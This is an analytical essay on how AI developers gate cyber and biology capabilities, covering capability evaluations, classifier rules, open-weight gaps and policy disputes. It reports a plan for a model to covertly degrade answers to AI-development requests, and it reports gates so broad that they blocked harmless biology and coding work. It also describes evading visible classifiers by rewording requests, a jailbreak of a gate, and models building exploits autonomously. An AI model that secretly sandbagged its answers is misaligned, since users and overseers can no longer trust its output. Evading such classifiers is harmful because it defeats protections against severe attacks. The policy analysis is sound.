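OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It can do so by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

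- With suitable tools and no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many critical systems in real use that are hardened, meaning specially protected against attack.
- It can devise and carry out complete, novel attack strategies against hardened targets when it has only a high-level goal.

OpenAI describes "High" capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability as opening unprecedented ones. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models rated "High" need strong safeguards before release, and those rated "Critical" also need them during development. For "Critical" models, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

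OpenAI first applied its "High" level in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex. *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no definitive evidence at the time that the model could fully automate attacks, and applied the level as a precaution. OpenAI was similarly unsure about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached "Critical".

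OpenAI bases that judgement on benchmarks and on attacks that its experts supervised. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also found two previously unknown V8 flaws and used them in an exploit chain. OpenAI says it is reporting both to the maintainers. The test had asked only for exploits of known flaws, so these two discoveries are better evidence for "Critical" than the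 score.

The supervised attacks match the first "Critical" condition most closely. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and an operating system, standard research tools and up to 64 sub-agents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of the task. The experts could intervene for safety and check results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit.

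The outside security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several new zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

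That last finding is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts may have seen more because they let the model work longer or with more sub-agents, or because the two groups mean different things by "hardened". The published evidence strongly supports the claim that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, but OpenAI's judgement that it can do so in *many* hardened systems is based on a small number of described cases.

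### Defenders, operators and costs

AISI's simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not tell whether it could attack well-defended ones. In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, Astra succeeded on 52% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%, so the newer model improved at exploitation without a comparable improvement in evasion.

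The tests also provide little evidence about what people can do with a model's help. OpenAI notes that human researchers normally direct such a system, share their own ideas with it and stop it from following dead ends. A skilled attacker with Astra could achieve more than Astra did alone. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. They do not report how many such attempts failed. Unlike the biology trials, none of these tests compared people who had the model with people who did not, so they measure the model's ability more directly than they measure uplift.

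Costs are easier to estimate, as long as failed runs are counted. The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic's whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. For the network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so a full-length attempt would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. A criminal group could afford that, and AISI expects that larger budgets would produce better results.

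### The time it takes to install a fix

A flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, the maintainer writes a patch and users install it. Publishing the patch creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some machines still have. Building an exploit from a patch used to take scarce experts days or weeks, which gave users time to update.

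Xiao and colleagues measured how much of that time remains. They gave models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and tested them on the engine alone, without internet access. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour and had built eight within about 12 hours. Fixes reached users a median of 19 days after they appeared in Mozilla's public code. Mozilla has since begun releasing its smaller updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

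For Windows, the models had to work without source code. Mythos Preview still turned 8 of 21 patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Hospitals and factories often take much longer to install patches because they cannot easily shut down their equipment.

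These delays make early access valuable to defenders. If defenders get a capable model months before attackers do, they can find old flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes while few others can exploit them. If both sides get it on the same day, attackers can start at once, while defenders still have to wait for every user to update.

This argument was the basis for Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The company had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, and wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. In October it moved Glasswing's members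 into one tier of a wider verification programme.

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, which also alarmed people at first. The comparison is imperfect because fuzzers find crashes but don't write exploits. A head start also helps defenders only if flaws are fixed about as fast as they are found, but as of April, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of those Mythos Preview had found. In February, Carlini and colleagues had warned that the usual 90-day period between reporting a flaw and making it public might become unworkable with so many flaws to fix.

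The defenders' head start may also be short. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. In September, five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. Such restrictions can extend the head start, but only until an equally capable model becomes available without them.

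## Judging whether a gate is justified

Showing that a model is dangerous does not settle whether its developer should block part of it, because the block also takes help away from people with good reasons to ask. The argument for accepting that cost has five premises:

1. The harm would be extreme and hard to reverse.
2. The model gives people help towards that harm beyond what other sources offer.
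3. Few legitimate users need the help that the gate withholds.
4. A classifier can separate the restricted requests from the rest well enough.
5. No less restrictive measure would reduce the risk as much.

In its August 2026 account of Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic relied on most of these premises but did not claim that few legitimate users would suffer. It said it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate biology users.

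All five are matters of degree. A developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence that the model helps when the harm could be a pandemic than when it is a week's lost work at one company.

### Severity and added help

The risk of extreme harm is a stronger reason for a biology gate than for a cyber gate. A contagious disease keeps spreading after its release, and nobody can recall it. A cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid might reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but most break-ins do far less damage. Victims can often restore their systems from backups, and an exploit loses most of its value once its targets have installed the fix. The case for a cyber gate depends more on the number of attacks. Criminals break into computers every day, and one exploit can work on thousands of machines, while a biological attacker also needs a laboratory and materials.

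A common objection to both gates is that the information is already public. This is right for single facts, and developers largely accept it, as Anthropic did with the formula for sarin. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) also leaves out information that people can find in substantially similar form without a foundation model.

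But a library doesn't provide help with choosing among thousands of papers, adapting a method to the user's equipment or working out why the last attempt failed. Reviewers of Mythos 5 described this kind of help, and it is mainly what the biology gate withholds. The objection that the information is already public is even weaker for zero-days, because an unknown flaw is by definition not in any public source. The evidence that models add to what users could do without them is also more direct for software, where models have broken into real programs in tests. In biology, the laboratory trial with novices found no clear effect, and the stronger claims are about expert teams.

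Fable 5's gate should be judged against the fallback model, since a blocked user of Anthropic's apps still gets an answer from Claude Opus. The gate removes only the extra capability Fable 5 has over Opus. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The difference is large in exploit development but less uniform in biology, where the older Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5 on one virology design task, although Anthropic attributes that result to the length of the answers.

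Other companies' models also count as alternative sources of the blocked help. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If several models on the market can do this, a gate on one of them achieves much less.

### Legitimate users and the limits of sorting

Few people have a peaceful reason to ask for help turning a pathogen into a weapon, so a narrow biology gate blocks little legitimate work. Fable 5's launch gate was far wider. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though Fable soon answered it normally. Even after the August update, Anthropic described the model as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

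The gate was so wide because harmless and harmful research can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating snake-venom components that make blood pressure crash. A weapons programme can disguise its work as such research, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to do so.

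In June, Anthropic's classifier could not yet distinguish harmless from dual-use biology precisely enough, so the company had it separate biology from nearly everything else, which is much easier. This made the sorting more dependable, but the classifier also flagged biologists' harmless requests.

A gate on software exploits also obstructs people who would repair the damage. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. These issues were found, not necessarily fixed, but attackers can still exploit any real flaw that defenders miss. At launch, only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5. Most other software maintainers had to use Opus for such work until September, when Fable 5.1 allowed them to search for flaws.

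A cyber gate hinders defenders less if it blocks help with only the later steps of an attack, such as chaining exploits or attacking a live target, but it still hinders penetration testers and some maintainers. A broad cyber gate is therefore hard to justify unless defenders can get the blocked help another way. A narrow gate on weapons biology needs fewer exceptions, but the broad biology gate of June 2026 had the same weakness as a broad cyber gate.

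### Less restrictive measures

A developer could ban people who break its terms of service. This works against customers who want to keep their accounts, but does little to stop a foreign weapons programme or a criminal who can open a new account. Reviewing conversations afterwards is more promising for biology, where a project may take weeks and involve many questions. It is less useful against exploit writing, since Mythos Preview took under an hour to turn one Firefox fix into a working exploit.

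A developer that blocks fewer requests and monitors more of them interferes less with people's work but intrudes more on their privacy. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to two years if it flags a policy violation, and that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model over data retention.

Other companies could also help prevent harm at later stages. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders, and software makers can deliver fixes faster. Both measures would help whether or not a model is gated. But a capable model might weaken DNA screening, so Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA fragments that get past it.

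Anthropic defends the June gate mainly by comparing it with holding back the whole model. It says that perfecting the safeguards first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, makes the same comparison from the user's side, arguing that without the gated release, users would in practice have got Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. That is a good answer to a novelist or an accountant, but for a virologist, the gated release was almost the same as a delayed one during those weeks or months. The comparison also doesn't show that a somewhat narrower gate would have been too dangerous.

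### How widely people accept the purpose

The norm against biological weapons is old and nearly universal. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has close to 190 member states. It bans developing or producing biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, and it obliges each government to prevent such work on its territory. The treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. States that break the rule have generally hidden or denied it, which suggests they know they would find little support. But the treaty does not specify which questions a private company's software may answer, and biology requests are hard to sort because sorting them depends on the same test of peaceful purpose.

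No comparable treaty bans finding or possessing exploits. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime makes it a crime to access systems without authorisation or supply tools for doing so, but exempts tools for authorised testing and protection. Governments also acknowledge keeping some undisclosed flaws for their own use. The established norm is therefore that attacking a system requires permission, and a classifier usually can't determine from source code alone whether a user has it.

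The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both fields. It lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, including offensive cyber capability and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Its examples of suitable measures include filtering inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta declined, citing legal uncertainty.

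California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk differently for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes ordinary help to a human hacker. Large developers must publish how they deal with these risks, but they can choose their own safeguards. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for government tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks and for screening of DNA orders, but not for mandatory classifiers.

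These texts, together with Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, are good evidence that governments and leading developers want to stop AI from helping with mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks. They are much weaker evidence that the public accepts the gates. In the survey of national security experts, 70% saw a meaningful biological risk from AI, now or within a few years, but this measured fear rather than acceptance of the gates. A better survey would ask whether people would accept having a question about their own laboratory results blocked in return for a lower risk of an attack.

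There is less agreement on where the boundary should be. Anthropic moved it repeatedly between June and November 2026. Its August biology update and the 5.1 and 5.2 releases allowed more, but the cyber classifier it added after the Amazon jailbreak flagged more harmless coding work.

Within three days of Fable 5's launch, there was open conflict over who should set the boundary. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic had to restrict access for all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. InfoQ links the order to the jailbreak found at Amazon, whose security team had reportedly brought it to the White House. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic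 would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to a notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

The company and the government both wanted to restrict the cyber capability, but they had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model from the market. Afterwards, Anthropic called for a shared industry standard for judging the severity of jailbreaks.

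### The hidden limits on AI development

When it launched, Fable 5 also restricted work on frontier language models, such as building systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), linking many machines to train one model, or designing specialised chips. The reaction to this restriction helps show which parts of a gate people object to.

For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic told users when a classifier had sent their request to Opus. For AI development, it planned to have Fable give a less useful answer without telling the user. It could do this by changing the prompt before it reached the model, by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, or by using a small set of additional trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It had disclosed the policy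 on page 13 of a 319-page system card.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the card. It feared that Fable would speed up developers building similarly risky systems without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop developers willing to break it. Anthropic later also cited national security. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that the company wanted to keep foreign adversaries from getting ahead of the United States in frontier chips and language models.

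The backlash began within hours of the launch on Tuesday, 9 June. Late on Wednesday, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible, but did not remove it. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for biology and cybersecurity, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

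Anthropic is right that a visible classifier has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, because users who see every block can reword a request until it gets through. A hidden classifier can be narrower because evaders get no feedback. But Anthropic had already accepted the extra blocking of harmless work in biology and cybersecurity, where it considered the dangers grave. Zvi adds that secrecy shifts the burden to people whose requests are never restricted. If 0.03% of requests get a weakened answer and nobody knows which, every researcher with a disappointing answer has to wonder whether it was deliberately weakened.

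Concealment was the most widespread complaint, and for some critics the main one. On launch day, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible biology and cyber filters were frustrating but consistent, and asked why Anthropic had not used the same kind of classifier for AI research. After Anthropic reversed the policy, he wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than restricting access would have. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had called the policy "secret sabotage". Zvi reports that Ball thought the company then corrected itself quickly, and that he considered the other safeguards crude but basically necessary for now.

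The commercial motive also mattered. Lambert saw the hidden limits as a way to entrench Anthropic's market position, and Ball warned that they strengthened the case for seeing AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Goldman also quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, who objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried. He said this would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the advance. Telling users about the limits through an on-screen notice would not correct that imbalance.

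Zvi replies that a company may reasonably refuse to let customers use its product to build a rival. That defends the restriction as a business decision, but it doesn't justify presenting it as a safety measure. Doing so can also make users distrust the biology and cyber gates, because those who suspect a commercial motive for one restriction will look for it in the others.

A third group rejected the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the visible notices but thought dropping this whole category of refusals would be much better. In posts quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already catching its work on running models on graphics chips. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's project to develop an AI scientist, argued that the limits would hold back medical research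 that depends on machine learning. These are a few prominent people in the affected profession, so we can't infer from their views how most users felt. But their objections show that the reversal dealt with only one of the complaints.

The AI-development gate also meets the five premises less well than the gates on weapons biology and exploits do. The harm it is meant to prevent is indirect, because it depends on what another company builds and how carefully, and Anthropic was unsure how severe it would be. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, which makes the added help harder to call dangerous. The gate affects academics who study how models work, among others. A less deceptive measure was available, since Anthropic announced one the next day.

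### Who decides, and who gets in

Even when a gate is well argued, a private company still decides who may do certain kinds of science. Anthropic can reply that every supplier chooses its customers and that somebody has to make the decision on launch day. But there are few companies at the frontier, so a refusal from one of them matters more than a refusal from an ordinary shop. Lambert adds that science advances when independent people test one another's ideas, and that this can't happen inside a single laboratory. Researchers cited in Exame's *Anthropic volta atrás em medida que impedia construção de IAs avançadas* (2026) made a similar point about AI development becoming concentrated in a few rich organisations.

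Users would not necessarily be freer if a government made the decision instead. The June export controls cut off ordinary customers worldwide for more than two weeks. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reports that businesses still worried about an American "kill switch" after access returned, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a US-led international forum to set safety standards. It also describes another covert measure that Anthropic withdrew, code in its programming tool that tracked whether users might belong to Chinese AI laboratories.

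A company can answer the charge of private power more convincingly by limiting its own discretion. It can publish its rules, notify users of every block, let outsiders test the classifiers and hear appeals. Anthropic does some of this. For example, API users can submit an appeal form when they think a safeguard has flagged them by mistake, though the appeal goes to Anthropic, the company that made the block.

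Exemptions tend to reach large institutions first because they have legal departments and security staff, and a developer can easily check their identity. Project Glasswing started with companies such as Apple and Microsoft, while many of the open-source components their products use depend on a few volunteers. Including the Linux Foundation helped, but maintainers with no institution behind them still had to wait. This is unfair, and in software it is also a security risk, because an attacker who can't get into the large company may get in through the volunteer's code. Lambert proposed that Anthropic run a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the AI-research safeguards. The same idea applies to small laboratories and independent security researchers, although checking them costs more per person.

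### When open-weight models catch up

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can't make users run a classifier alongside it, ban users or withdraw the model later. Trained refusals remain, but people with the weights can often remove them easily. Critics therefore question whether gates are worth the inconvenience to defenders and scientists if open-weight models will soon match the gated ones.

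The best evidence on timing is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks in fields such as vulnerability research and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

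The longer estimate rests on fewer tests because AISI has only a small set of simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the gap may be slightly smaller than estimated. The open models' safeguards barely hindered testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

The gap matters more because an attacker with an open model can afford more failed attempts. A full-length network attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

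If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one equivalent to Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026, would appear between August and November. AISI cautions against such forecasts because its comparison covers the period before the large jump in capability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation supports this caution. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development.

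So a cyber gate probably gives defenders months of what AISI calls preparation time. Their work in that time lasts, because a flaw they fix in the second month is still fixed when the open model arrives in the seventh. Four months is several times the 19 days that Firefox fixes typically took to reach users. Writing the fixes takes longer, though, so the delay is most useful if the people who write patches have access to the gated model during those months.

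As open models improve, some blocks lose their justification. Opus 4.6 had already found hundreds of serious flaws in open-source code, and by June an open-weight model performed at a similar level on AISI's short tasks. Blocking Fable users from searching source code for flaws therefore offered less protection by September, when Anthropic ended that block, than it would have in February. The case for withholding Mythos-level exploit writing lasted longer because open models were still well behind on it.

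AISI's figures don't apply to biology, and the institute warns against using them for other capabilities. A few months' delay also helps defenders less in biology than in software, because there is no equivalent of a software patch, and vaccines, stockpiles and laws on DNA screening can take years. But a biological attack takes longer to prepare than a software attack, so a few months without the model's help may delay an attacker or leave more time for somebody to notice. How much a temporary biology gate achieves depends on whether developers of open-weight models withhold the same capability before their models reach that level, for instance by leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

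## Writing the rules: harmful, dual-use and harmless requests

A policy against helping anyone build a biological weapon is too general for a classifier to apply to a question about growing a virus, so someone must first write down which questions and answers count as help. Anthropic calls its rules for separating restricted content from allowed content a constitution. The company uses them to produce the examples that the classifier learns from, so mistakes in the rules carry over into the classifier's decisions.

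### From a policy to a rulebook

Rule writers need some idea of how an attacker would use the model. OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios for its biological and chemical safeguards, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker. It used them to work out the stages of a weapons project, and it tests its safeguards against those stages. The company keeps the scenarios private because they could help a real attacker, though it showed them to selected outside reviewers. Rule writers can use a breakdown like this to consider what a person would ask at each stage and which answers would get them past an obstacle.

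They also have to describe harmless content in detail, or the classifier may learn to flag anything that sounds dangerous. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier that covers many kinds of harm, including fraud and self-harm. The classifier's constitution has 29 harmful and 17 harmless policy areas, which the developers divided into 2,940 subcategories. They say earlier open classifiers had roughly 9 to 14 categories.

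For every harmful subcategory, they also generated a harmless counterpart with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a different purpose. A request for help attacking a hospital with working ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay) could be paired with a hospital administrator's question about how ransomware gets into a network. Both mention ransomware and hospitals, so the classifier cannot tell them apart by keywords.

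Some evidence suggests that the quality of the rules matters as well as their number. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads a model's internal activity as the model writes. It generally beat similar detectors on biological and chemical weapons, but not on "high-stakes" conversations in general. The researchers think this was partly because experts had informed the biology and chemistry rules, while the general rules were broad and no expert had checked them. But the general conversations were also only about a tenth as long, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the rules.

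Anthropic revised its biology rules for the August 2026 update to Fable 5. Over several weeks, it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier and checked that harmful content and dual-use research still generally triggered it.

### Why the middle band is hard

Anthropic sorts biology requests into three bands: clearly harmful, such as how to make a pathogen more suitable as a weapon; clearly harmless, such as what a blood test result means; and dual-use, which falls between them. Fable 5 withholds help with harmful and dual-use requests, and with some probably harmless ones as a safety margin.

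People with very different views about AI would sort the clear cases the same way. They would disagree about dual-use requests because the harm depends on what the person will do with the answer, which is often unclear from the request.

In Anthropic's example of live vaccines, the manufacturer has to produce a large quantity of the pathogen, usually in a weakened form, and keep it alive until a patient receives it. A person planning an attack with the same organism would have to solve similar problems. Rules that restrict help with growing dangerous pathogens therefore obstruct the manufacturer, but if they make an exception for vaccine work, an attacker can claim to be making a vaccine.

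The difficulty extends beyond infectious disease. The blood pressure drug captopril is synthetic and contains no venom, but it came out of research on snake venom. Researchers had to identify which components of the venom lowered blood pressure and how they worked, and a poisoner might want to know the same things.

Both projects are easy to recognise as medicine once the vaccine or drug exists. A classifier has to decide much earlier, usually from one conversation about one step, when the vaccine researcher may be asking only why a culture keeps dying.

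### Fable 5's boundary in biology

Since the August update, Fable 5 has answered everyday health questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means, and questions from people learning biology. Healthcare professionals can also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use still go to a weaker model, which in August was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives virology, toxicology and molecular design (designing new molecules such as proteins or drugs) as examples of dual-use fields.

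Anthropic presumably chose the three fields because they cover pathogens, poisons and the means of creating new ones, but they also include a large share of medical research.

The restricted categories are subjects, while the allowed ones are mostly situations, such as learning or caring for a patient, so a request can fall into both. A doctor treating an overdose has a clinical question about toxicology, and a student revising for an exam on viruses has an educational question about virology. Anthropic's public description doesn't specify which category takes precedence. The full constitution can address such cases individually, but users have to ask their question to find out whether it is allowed.

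### Anthropic's categories in cybersecurity

Anthropic has published much more about which requests it blocks in cybersecurity. Its older rules, for models less capable than Fable, had two restricted categories. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defines "prohibited use" as activities with little or no legitimate defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale. "High-risk dual use" covers activities that defenders also need, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building tools for simulated attacks. Anthropic blocked both by default. Defenders could apply to have the dual-use block lifted, but prohibited use stayed blocked even for approved users.

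After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a longer list for that model, with four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining an administrator's rights, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until the company can better limit access to trustworthy users |
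| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can also find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, and treat most blocks as mistakes |

Fraud without malware, cheating in games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets fall outside these categories. Anthropic covers some of these activities with separate classifiers and does not consider others harmful.

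Anthropic puts requests in the prohibited category when helping would benefit attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited activities. For example, a bank's security team might copy dummy files out of its own network to test whether the alarms go off. Anthropic blocks these requests anyway because the possible harm is great and real attackers often use the same techniques.

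The test for high-risk dual-use requests is instead "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", in Anthropic's words. A penetration tester deliberately imitates a criminal, so both break into a system in the same way. The tester has a contract authorizing the work, but the classifier has no access to it. Anthropic therefore blocked the whole category for Fable 5's general users rather than judging each case.

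The rule on finding vulnerabilities is the hardest to apply. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, since this would help attackers little and let defenders fix them. It wanted to block the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. But a maintainer who asks the model to check some code doesn't know which kind of flaw it contains, and a classifier can't determine this from the request alone. The difficulty of a flaw becomes clearer after the model has found it. The boundary between the two kinds also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

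By autumn Anthropic had a simpler rule for this activity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, says all users of its generally available models can find vulnerabilities in their own source code. They can also review code for security problems, patch known flaws, sort through security alerts and work out how a system they are building might be attacked. A classifier usually cannot check who owns a piece of code, however, and anyone can download an open-source project and describe it as theirs.

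The same help page warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation (checking that an exploit works). This seems to conflict with the July list, which classed taking malware apart as benign. Analysts can't tell whether Anthropic now intends to block malware analysis or is only warning them about blocks it doesn't intend.

### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI describes its cyber boundary mainly by the outcomes it wants to prevent. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must keep malicious users from the two abilities that define its "Critical" level, exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems and carrying out complete attacks. The system card for Astra describes three catastrophes that the company has in mind:

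- an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software
- disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- an intrusion into international finance that causes billions of dollars in damage

Few requests mention any of these outcomes, so OpenAI has to block earlier, more ordinary steps. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version of Astra reviews code for security and writes patches but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. This is close to Anthropic's position in October, as both companies let the public find and fix flaws but withhold the means of exploiting them.

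The similarity is harder to see in biology, because Anthropic names fields of research while OpenAI describes attackers. OpenAI's "High" level concerns a novice working with a known pathogen, and its "Critical" level concerns an expert pursuing a new one. OpenAI expects novices to probe the model persistently for dual-use information. It is less concerned about one answer slipping past one layer of safeguards, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help with problems specific to their project. For OpenAI, then, much of the risk at the "High" level lies in the middle band, where a person could collect many answers that each look like ordinary research.

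OpenAI is also preparing for a model that reaches "Critical" in biology. At a two-day workshop, 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists helped it identify five areas where an expert team would gain most from AI: new ideas, novel designs, help in the laboratory, help with operations, and laboratory automation. These are kinds of help rather than fields like virology. If OpenAI turned them into rules, the rules would depend more on the help a person receives than on the subject they ask about.

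OpenAI also draws the boundary in different places for different people. It earlier promised to refuse requests that would enable "clear cyber abuse" and to be as helpful as possible with legitimate defence and education, but many requests are neither clearly abusive nor clearly legitimate. Astra refuses more of these requests when they come from flagged users, so the text of a request no longer determines which band it belongs to. This makes sense if OpenAI's suspicion is well founded, but a wrongly flagged user may not know why the model refuses something it does for a colleague.

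### Topic, actionability and intent

These published boundaries use three kinds of test: what the request is about, how directly someone could act on the answer, and what the person seems to want. Two harmless requests show how the tests differ. A student asks how viruses mutate, and the maintainer of an open-source image library asks the model to confirm a reported bug in which a malformed file crashes the library.

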